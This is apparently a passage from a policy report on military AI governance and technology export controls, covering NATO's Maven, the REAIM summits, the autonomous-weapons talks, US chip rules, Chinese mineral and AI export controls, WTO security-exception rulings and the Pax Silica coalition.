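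Britain would want to add its own footage to the training data, since a tool trained in a desert may do badly in a northern European winter. The country that supplies intelligence normally controls who else may see it, so Britain could not pass on French footage without France's consent. Footage of identifiable people may also raise privacy and human rights questions. If a country withdraws consent after engineers have trained a model on its footage, they cannot easily remove the footage's effect on the model.

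The model is subject to American arms-export rules. The AUKUS exemption could remove the need for a licence if both organisations are approved and the technology is not on the excluded list. Poland is in NATO but not AUKUS, so it would normally need a licence for the same model. Britain would also need American permission to pass the model on to Poland. This could apply even after British engineers had improved it, because American controls often still apply to American technology in foreign products.

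Finally, Britain needs the test results because it has joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires each party to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law. The United States has not ratified that protocol, although the Pentagon carries out its own legal reviews. British lawyers could not just adopt the American conclusion, and would want to know how often the tool mistakes a tractor for a tank. But an enemy could use a record of the tool's mistakes to hide from it, so the United States has good reason to classify the results.

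AUKUS has dealt mainly with the third barrier, export licences. A similar arrangement across NATO would have to satisfy 32 governments, which helps explain why NATO buys some systems centrally.

### Principles meant for rivals too

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. Endorsing states accept ten measures, including legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, training for users and rigorous testing. They should also be able to audit their military AI and deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Much of this resembles NATO's principles, so the declaration mainly offered allied practice to a wider group of states.

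The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy has no legal force and bans nothing. Endorsing states promise to publish "appropriate information" about what they have done, but each decides what is appropriate. Fifty-four states, not including China or Russia, had endorsed it by March 2024, when the State Department hosted their first full meeting, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Steene and Jenks, in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, describe it as the "beginning of a process", but the process relied on American leadership. By early 2026, Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, were suggesting that other countries take over its training work.

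The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The organisers set out to include China, and at first they succeeded.

| Summit | States attending | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Not comparable | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 on the day, 45 by July | No | No |

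The Seoul figures come from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*. DW reported that the organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. The latest count for A Coruña comes from the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Press reports in February gave a lower figure, which made the decline look steeper. Even with the latest count, 53% of the states attending have endorsed the Spanish text, compared with 64% in Seoul.

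The Seoul text included a pledge to "maintain human control and involvement" in actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). China declined to endorse it, but two months later Xi and Biden affirmed a narrower version in Lima. The A Coruña text omits nuclear weapons. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds the omission unsurprising because every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear risks. Those governments may accept human control as a policy but object to other states setting conditions on their arsenals.

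In A Coruña, states accepted 20 principles, including clear chains of command and human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that some governments held back because they were unsure about future relations between the United States and Europe, and that others disliked endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear that they will restrict themselves more than their adversaries will.

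Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, gave an explanation based on the same fear. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises Jin's argument that vague principles could lock in the advantage of countries already ahead. Jin also thought military secrecy would make any rule very hard to check. China's delegation nevertheless told the summit that weapons should always remain under human control.

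The refusals also divided allies. Australia and Britain endorsed the text, but the United States, their AUKUS partner, did not. Of NATO's 32 members, 24 are on the Spanish list. Besides the United States, the missing members include Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus. Fear of Russia may be part of the reason, but Finland and Norway also border Russia and endorsed the text.

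### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose parties can add protocols on particular weapons. The convention has 128 parties and five protocols, the latest from 2003. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

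Governments' main legal dispute over autonomous weapons is whether existing law is enough. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. If a drone circles for hours and then picks a target by itself, its commander must make these judgements before knowing what the target will be. Russia argues that existing law already covers such weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary guidelines. Most governments say that the law was not written with automated targeting in mind and that new limits are necessary.

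Support for negotiations was broad before the review conference in November 2026. On 29 October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for negotiations on an instrument, and nine abstained. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, lists the five that voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The United States was therefore the only NATO member to vote against. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed 30 days of negotiations over two years to produce a draft protocol by 2028. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft by the end of 2027.

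The conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the proposal began as a mandate to "negotiate" a binding protocol. By the final night, supporters had accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", which left its legal status open. At about 2:00 the text still included a mandate to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer included the prohibitions.

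An expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. Løvold, whose newsletter favours a treaty, considers the outcome another veto for Russia and the United States. The experts now have to produce a text, which supports the Swiss view, but either country can still block it in 2028.

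Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it elsewhere, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way could establish a norm, but it would leave out some of the countries most able to build the weapons.

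A treaty banning autonomous weapons would complicate alliances. If most European governments banned a type of weapon that American forces used, European officers would need to know what help they could lawfully give those forces. The cluster munitions treaty lets its members take part in military operations with states outside it, but still forbids them to use the weapons themselves. A treaty on autonomous weapons would need a similar clause, which would be harder to draft because an officer can refuse to fire a cluster shell, while European surveillance data may flow automatically into an American system that chooses targets.

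### Who controls a shared system?

Palantir's AI system Maven became fully operational at NATO in June 2026, and by October Europeans were asking whether the United States could turn it off. On 13 October, Ukraine accused Washington of slowing its access to Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service. Elon Musk said the American military set the limits, and President Trump denied responsibility. Palantir's Louis Mosley then said that neither the company nor the American government could switch off NATO's Maven, according to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026).

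The assurance is plausible, though it comes from the supplier. A satellite operator carries each message over its own network and can slow the traffic at any time, whereas software can keep running on a customer's computers without the supplier. NATO's governability principle still requires that someone be able to stop Maven, and NATO would want to hold that power itself.

Suppliers and governments can also control a system without switching it off. Military software needs regular updates to fix security flaws, read data from new sensors and recognise new enemy equipment. If Palantir stopped providing these updates, Maven would still run but would become less useful and easier to attack. The American government could cause the same problems by using export rules to restrict technical support or by denying allies newer models. A supplier can also shape a system by choosing what to improve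 first. A British vice admiral quoted by Janes raised a separate concern about data, saying NATO needed to be careful about "pouring data in and pulling data out".

The first argument for integration is that Maven already exists and works. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) noted that American commands around the world already used it when NATO bought it. European and American staff can therefore plan with the same information. Most European countries could not afford to build an equivalent, and 31 separate systems would be hard to connect in a crisis. *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, considers it reckless of European officials to move away from American technology. Karp has an obvious commercial interest, but a government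 that gives up a working system before it has a replacement takes a risk.

The argument for national control is that allies may disagree at a critical moment. The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, during a dispute over peace talks. A European government that relied on American targeting software might hesitate to act against Washington's wishes, even without a threat. ICDS therefore wants Europeans to be able to use advanced military AI without the United States, and to build the industry this requires. That would take years, because Europe depends on foreign suppliers for most advanced chips and for leading models.

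France and Germany have opted out of Palantir's Maven, and France has built its own system, Arcadia. This reduces their dependence on Palantir, but they still need to work with NATO headquarters, which uses Maven. A cheaper protection for other allies would be a contract that gives NATO control over the system. NATO could require that Maven run on NATO computers, that data remain in a format other software can read, and that NATO staff be able to maintain the system for a fixed period without Palantir. It could then disconnect Palantir during an exercise to see how long the system remained useful.

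## Export controls and the security exception in trade law

European allies fear that the United States might cut off technology they depend on. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. China has responded with controls on minerals and, in October 2026, with a draft list of AI technologies that companies could no longer export freely. World trade law forbids most export bans but excuses some on security grounds. China has challenged the American controls under that law, but the WTO cannot give a final ruling if the losing side appeals.

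### How chip controls work

An export control forbids the sale or transfer of a technology abroad or requires a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American controls on chips. A company that wants to sell to a Chinese cloud provider first checks a control list, which describes the items that need a licence and the countries for which they need one. For AI chips, the list relies mainly on a measure of speed called total processing performance (TPP):

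TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so a count of operations alone would depend on which format the maker chose to quote. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It performs half as many on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368.

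The threshold of 4,800 for total processing performance (TPP) comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised rules from a year earlier. The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold, and the H20's is less than half of it. A second test covers small chips that are fast for their size, because a buyer could otherwise combine many of them. Under this test, a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs a licence if its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres is 5.92 or more. The H20's result is about 2.9, so it was below this limit too.

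Total processing performance (TPP) doesn't measure how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. That speed often matters more for answering users' questions than for training a model. The H20 fetches data from memory faster than the H100, so it was more useful to Chinese companies than its TPP suggests.

If a sale needs a licence, officials consider who will use the chips and for what. Sellers also need a licence to supply many ordinary goods to organisations on BIS's Entity List. They must apply for one too if they know that a customer will pass chips on to a listed company, so they have to investigate their customers.

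American rules also apply to many goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip from a Taiwanese factory can need an American licence if the factory used American machines or design software, as almost every advanced factory does. BIS extended the rule in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions for chipmaking equipment because they had similar controls, which gave other governments a reason to adopt their own.

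### The current rule on sales to China

In December 2026 a company still needs a licence to sell China a chip above the threshold, but a rule in force since 15 January allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). BIS still presumes that it will refuse applications for chips that reach either limit.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB per second) | Position under these limits |
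|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below the 4,800 threshold |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Case-by-case review |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed refusal |

An applicant must certify that its exports will not delay chip deliveries to American customers. Its shipments to China of a chip such as the H200 may not exceed half of its shipments of that chip to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Applications to ship chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

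### From Wassenaar to national controls

Governments used to agree on most of these export controls together. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, has 42 member states, which keep common lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It is not a treaty, and each member applies the lists through its own laws. Members decide by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, can block new controls. China is not a member.

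The United States acted alone in October 2022, when it restricted exports of AI chips and the machines for making them. The rule first covered only chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered China the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower connections. The 2023 revision closed this gap by dropping the connection-speed test.

The United States needed its allies' help to restrict China's access to chipmaking machines. The Netherlands had withheld ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines from China since 2019. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for some less advanced machines, and Japan did the same for 23 types of equipment. Both countries acted under national law, so they did not need Russia's consent under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States has since sought firmer promises through alignment clauses in trade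 deals, which commit a partner to match or support US economic security measures.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to regulate chip sales worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into tiers. Close partners could buy freely, most others faced limits on quantity, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely excluded. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone copying the model would need them. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

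The new administration then changed its China policy repeatedly. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that even the H20 chip needed a licence, and in July it said it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the faster H200 to China if the government received 25% of the revenue, and the January 2026 rule set the conditions.

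### The November 2026 tightening

Chinese companies could still rent chips they could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS said that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS confirmed the opinion in 2014. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in a Malaysian data centre on chips it could not have imported.

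The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (15 November 2026) says the new rule should prevent companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions. Unusually, it states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China, so the same department negotiates on AI safety and writes chip restrictions.

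The rule took effect on 19 November, according to another law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them would exceed the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The rule would cover a cluster of that size, which provides about 32 million TPP. The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, so operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several of them.

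Data centres that already provide this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

Chip factories face stricter checks as well. They must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is an AI chip for data centres, and Morrison Foerster finds that the new rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise. US controls on advanced chips are now stricter in some respects than at the start of the year, but the new rule also formally cancels most of the 2025 country-tier rule, including the control on model weights.

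### China's controls on minerals

China's strongest means of retaliation are the minerals whose refining it dominates. Each control has its own status and expiry date:

| Measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, first clause | Dual-use goods for American military users or uses | In force |
| December 2024, second clause | Gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials for the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
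| April 2025 | Seven rare earths | In force, with case-by-case licences |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology, some battery materials, and foreign products with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's suspension of gallium export controls was due to expire in November, but China extended it by two months, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that exports for military use are still banned. An American chipmaker can therefore buy Chinese gallium for now, but a supplier to the Pentagon cannot.

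The rare-earth controls affect more countries. Since April 2025, exporters have needed licences for seven of these metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into the powerful magnets in electric cars and missiles. In October 2025, China announced controls on five more and, for the first time, on foreign products made with Chinese rare earths (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). A foreign product would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. China also said it would review advanced chips and AI with potential military uses case by case.

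This closely resembles the American foreign direct product rule, except that China's version relied on materials rather than machines and software. China suspended its rule after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and in November 2026 it extended the pause by two months while trade talks continued (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The Shenzhen summit brought no breakthrough on rare earths or chips (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Short extensions make it hard for foreign factories to plan and give Beijing a new chance to bargain every few weeks. This uncertainty is one reason for Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on supply chains.

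### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. They include 23 in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to the notice from 商务部 (2026), China's commerce ministry. The public could comment until 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or come under foreign control.

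The draft would ban 14 of the 40 technologies from export and restrict the other 26. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the proposed bans include the core technology of large models trained on China's most sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. They would also cover tools that use AI to generate malicious code.

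The restricted category would cover any large model that used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), or ranks among the ten most capable in the world, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article (荣, 2026). Agents have separate thresholds, such as choosing correctly among 200 or more outside software tools at least 90% of the time.

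Technology that a company has already made public, through an open-source release or a paper, would be exempt. Many leading Chinese models are open, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten, so the control would apply only to closed models such as Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters. The withdrawn American control on model weights also used 10<sup>26</sup> operations as its threshold and exempted open models, so the two governments had separately chosen similar criteria for which models to control.

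According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover a company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad, but not foreign customers who use a Chinese model through a website, app or API. China would automatically license some lower-risk cases, such as installation on the company's own foreign cloud. Xinhua reported that the commerce ministry also promised extra help for technology exports that members of WAICO, the Shanghai-based AI organisation, need for training, technology sharing and joint rules.

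A dispute over Meta's attempt to buy Manus helped prompt the draft. Manus, which had developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to be bought by Meta for at least $2 billion. China prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. 荣 argues that the case pushed China towards a permanent system for controlling such transfers.

The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that the list targets no particular country. It presents the ban on malicious-code tools as a way to keep AI under human control. That explanation is plausible, since China would probably welcome a similar American ban. It is less convincing for AI chip design, which the draft also covers, because China has long objected when the United States withholds chip technology.

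### What trade law forbids and excuses

Article XI of the GATT forbids members from banning or restricting exports through quotas, licences or other measures. It allows export taxes, and temporary restrictions to relieve critical shortages of food and other essential goods. The rule also covers informal measures. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled against Japan for pressing its chipmakers not to export below cost, even though no Japanese law banned such sales.

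In 2014, after complaints by the United States, the EU and Japan, WTO judges ruled that China's export quotas on rare earths broke Article XI and that its conservation argument did not excuse them. China abolished the quotas. It defends its current controls mainly on security grounds, so the 2014 ruling does not settle whether they are legal.

The security exception in Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or to trade in arms or other goods that supply a military establishment, or be taken during war or another "emergency in international relations". For decades governments disagreed over whether a panel could review a member's use of the exception. The United States still maintains that each state judges for itself.

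### The transit and steel rulings

A WTO panel first interpreted the exception in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine complained that Russia had blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia claimed there was an emergency and argued that the panel had no power to question that claim.

The panel disagreed. It held that the words "which it considers" give a government discretion over what is necessary, but do not let it decide whether one of the three circumstances exists. It then asked four things:

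1. Was there an emergency? The panel defined one as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. The conflict between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 clearly qualified.
2. Did the government act during the emergency?
3. Had it explained its security interests in good faith? The further a situation is from war, the more precise the explanation must be.
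4. Could the measure plausibly protect those interests?

Russia passed all four tests and won. The last test is lenient, but a government can still fail it. A 2020 panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but saw no connection between that emergency and the Saudi government's failure to prosecute a company that was pirating Qatari sports broadcasts.

In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on foreign steel and aluminium, arguing that a global glut threatened industries its armed forces needed. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each complained, and WTO panels ruled for all four in December 2022. The panels held that an emergency in international relations must be comparable to war in gravity, and that excess steel production was not. Another panel applied similar reasoning that month when it rejected an American rule requiring goods from Hong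 Kong to be labelled "China". It noted that the United States and Hong Kong still traded and cooperated in many areas despite the political dispute.

### China's complaint over chips

China opened a WTO dispute over the chip controls in December 2022 by requesting consultations, the first stage of a case. No panel has ruled on it. Leaving aside the security exception, China could probably show that the controls break trade rules, because Article XI expressly covers export licences and the United States reviews some licence applications with a presumption of denial. The controls also treat China worse than other members, which conflicts with the most-favoured-nation rule.

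The outcome would then depend on Article XXI. The United States could argue that military tension over Taiwan is an emergency. That tension might meet the 2019 panel's standard of "heightened tension or crisis", but it probably would not meet the stricter reading from 2022. The United States and China still trade on a large scale, and their presidents met three times between May and November 2026, so the reasoning in the Hong Kong case would count heavily against the United States.

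The United States would have a better chance of defending its chip controls under the clause on goods that supply a military establishment, which the 2019 panel did not have to interpret. Chinese forces could use AI chips to design weapons, break into networks or pick out targets in satellite images. But the controls also cover chips used for online shopping and medical research. A panel would have to decide whether it is enough that a civilian buyer could pass chips to the army. If that were enough, the exception could cover almost any useful technology. But if the panel required proof for each shipment, a government could rarely act in time.

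American policy since 2025 has made the security defence harder. Some conditions in the January 2026 rule have an obvious security purpose, such as screening remote users. Others protect American customers' supply, and the government has asked for a share of the revenue. China could argue that a 25% payment does not make a dangerous chip safe to sell. The United States could reply that it is managing the size of its lead, and the rule does cite the need to maintain "technological superiority". But the 2019 panel warned governments against relabelling trade interests as security interests, and keeping a commercial lead comes close to that.

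China would face the same difficulty in defending its mineral controls. It announced the April 2025 controls two days after Trump unveiled large new tariffs, and it has since suspended others for months at a time during trade talks. A government that can suspend a measure as part of a trade deal will struggle to show that the measure is necessary for its essential security. China's ban on sales to American military users would be easier to defend because it fits the security exception's wording on military supplies.

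GATT covers only goods, so much of the newer policy falls partly outside these rules. Renting a chip over a network is a service, and China's draft deals largely with technology licences and company ownership. Services and intellectual property have their own WTO agreements, each with a security exception, but WTO members have promised much less on services than on goods.

### The missing appeals body

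A WTO panel's ruling becomes binding when members adopt it, which normally happens almost automatically. If the losing government appeals first, members have to wait for the Appellate Body to decide. That body needs three judges to hear a case. The United States has blocked new appointments since 2017, arguing that the judges had exceeded their powers, and the body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019.

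A government can therefore block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges. The United States did this with the steel and Hong Kong rulings in January 2023. Members have not adopted those rulings, so the United States has no legal duty to comply with them, and the countries that won cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate. If China won its chip case, the United States could block that ruling in the same way, which may explain why China has not pursued the case further. China can put pressure on the United States more quickly by restricting gallium exports.

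The EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and others have partly repaired the system by agreeing to arbitrate appeals among themselves. Japan or the EU could therefore obtain a binding ruling against China's rare-earth controls, but the United States could not, because it has not joined the arrangement.

Panels disagree about how grave an emergency must be for the security exception to apply, and no appeals body can choose between their readings. Governments that want to restrict technology can therefore each cite the reading that suits them.

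### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The clearest evidence that the controls have had an effect is that China has added far less compute than the United States since 2022. American companies also spend far more on data centres, so China would probably have trailed without the controls, though by less. Chinese developers have also described a shortage of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money.

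The effect of the controls on Chinese models is harder to measure. These models have trailed the best American ones by months, but nobody can observe how far behind they would have been without controls. Chinese companies stockpiled chips before each restriction took effect and could legally buy the H800 for much of 2023, so some of the effect would appear only years later.

Smuggling weakens the controls by an uncertain amount. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000, about 68 times the number that DeepSeek used to train V3. The range is wide because researchers must infer totals from court cases, online offers and traders' accounts. Democrats in the US House of Representatives are seeking records on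 whether officials mishandled an investigation in Singapore that involves Nvidia chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Critics of the controls, including Nvidia, argue that they have strengthened China's industry. Chinese chipmakers gained customers who would otherwise have bought American products, and the shortage of chips gave developers a reason to train models more cheaply. DeepSeek put the cost of computing for the final training run of its V3 model at under $6 million. If Chinese companies eventually make good AI chips, the United States will have lost a large market and its power to cut off supply. Chinese regulators apparently also see an advantage in relying less on American chips, since in 2025 they discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 after Washington had allowed its sale again.

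This argument is stronger about the future than about the present. China was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before 2022, so the controls cannot explain all of its progress, though they made the effort more urgent. DeepSeek trained V3 on American-designed chips that it could buy legally because the first American rule was poorly drafted. Its success shows that developers can do a lot with limited compute, but it is little evidence of how they would have managed without those chips. Efficient methods also help American developers, who can apply them to many more chips.

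The evidence suggests that the controls have reduced China's supply of compute and probably widened the gap between American and Chinese models by some months. They have not kept China from building models close to the frontier. How much those months help safety depends on whether American developers use them for testing and safeguards, which the export rules do not require.

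## Pax Silica, a coalition for AI supply chains

Export controls have given governments a reason to look for suppliers they trust, and Pax Silica is the main American attempt to organise that search. The United States launched the coalition in December 2025 to secure the minerals, energy, chips and data centres that AI needs. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads it. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound used to make silicon for chips. Participating governments have issued three main texts, none of which is a treaty.

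### The founding declaration

The *Pax Silica Declaration* (Government of Lithuania copy) is the coalition's founding text. Its signatories want to cooperate on every layer of the AI supply chain, from energy and mineral refining to chips, networks and frontier models, but they worded their aims loosely.

Pax Silica's members want to share practices on investment security, which usually means government checks on foreign buyers of sensitive companies. If a Chinese fund bid for a Japanese maker of chip chemicals, for example, Japan could ask other members what they knew about the fund. Members also support "a shared and trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors", but they set no criteria for trust, so each government can draw up its own list.

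Another aim is to protect private investment from overcapacity, which arises when factories can produce far more than buyers want at a price that covers costs. For example, the high price of gallium in Europe should make a new refinery there attractive, but if China lifted its restrictions and exported cheaply, the price could collapse before the refinery had repaid its loans. Signatories call coordination on overcapacity "essential" but have not chosen a method. They could guarantee a minimum price or tax Chinese gallium. A tax on one country's goods would need an exception from the most-favoured-nation rule, such as the one for goods sold below their normal price.

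Signatories see value in cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technology. The word "respective" means that members can help enforce each other's rules without adopting them.

The declaration does not name China, although Western governments often accuse China of overcapacity and dumping. It is also not binding. Signatories "believe", "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and they set up no secretariat, budget or procedure for disputes. The European Commission has confirmed that the text is a political statement without legal force, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's *Global Times*.

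### From seven signatories to 25

*Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, by the American think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed Pax Silica in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists nine members, including the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven signatories. Some of these counts probably include governments that attended the first summit and signed later. The Netherlands, for example, announced its participation only in June 2026.

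India joined in early 2026. It has more than 1.4 billion people and no defence treaty with the United States, so its membership gave the coalition a wider reach than a group of close American allies would have had. Indians disagreed about what kind of coalition it was. According to the Carnegie Endowment, popular media presented Pax Silica as a semiconductor group, and some commentators called it a "club" whose insiders could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The State Department had always described it as an AI initiative. The distinction matters to India because it makes few advanced chips but has many software engineers and AI users.

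The largest expansion came at a second summit in Washington in June. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan and Panama were among the countries that joined that week, and the European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June. The Commission argued in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that membership would strengthen chip supply chains, create business opportunities and contribute to Europe's "tech sovereignty". Tao cites a Euronews report in which French critics called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe" and said it would deepen the dependence on American suppliers that the EU wants to reduce.

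By August ITIF counted 25 signatories, probably 24 countries and the EU. No later count is higher.

Taiwan, Canada and the OECD attended the first summit as guests, as did the EU before it signed. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes the group as 24 countries "plus the European Union and Taiwan". Taiwan may be mentioned separately because most members do not recognise it as a state.

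### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, 35 governments also signed a separate statement on AI policy, including at least ten that had not signed the supply-chain declaration.

The first shared priority in the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is "Promoting Pro-innovation Regulation". Signatories support policies "that advance technological innovation and promote investment". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. ITIF adds that the statement concerns wider access to AI and stronger digital infrastructure.

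The wording leaves governments more freedom than MLex's summary suggests. A country with demanding safety laws could argue that predictable rules attract investment, and the clause on regulation would not oblige it to repeal them. The American motive is clearer, as the Trump administration sees AI as a source of growth rather than a technology to constrain. "There's no ceiling to technology," Helberg said at the time, according to IANS' *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). G20 ministers endorsed a similar preference for light regulation in September.

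### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten governments signed a more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, on 15 November 2026 at a retreat that Helberg convened in San Francisco. The signatories were the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

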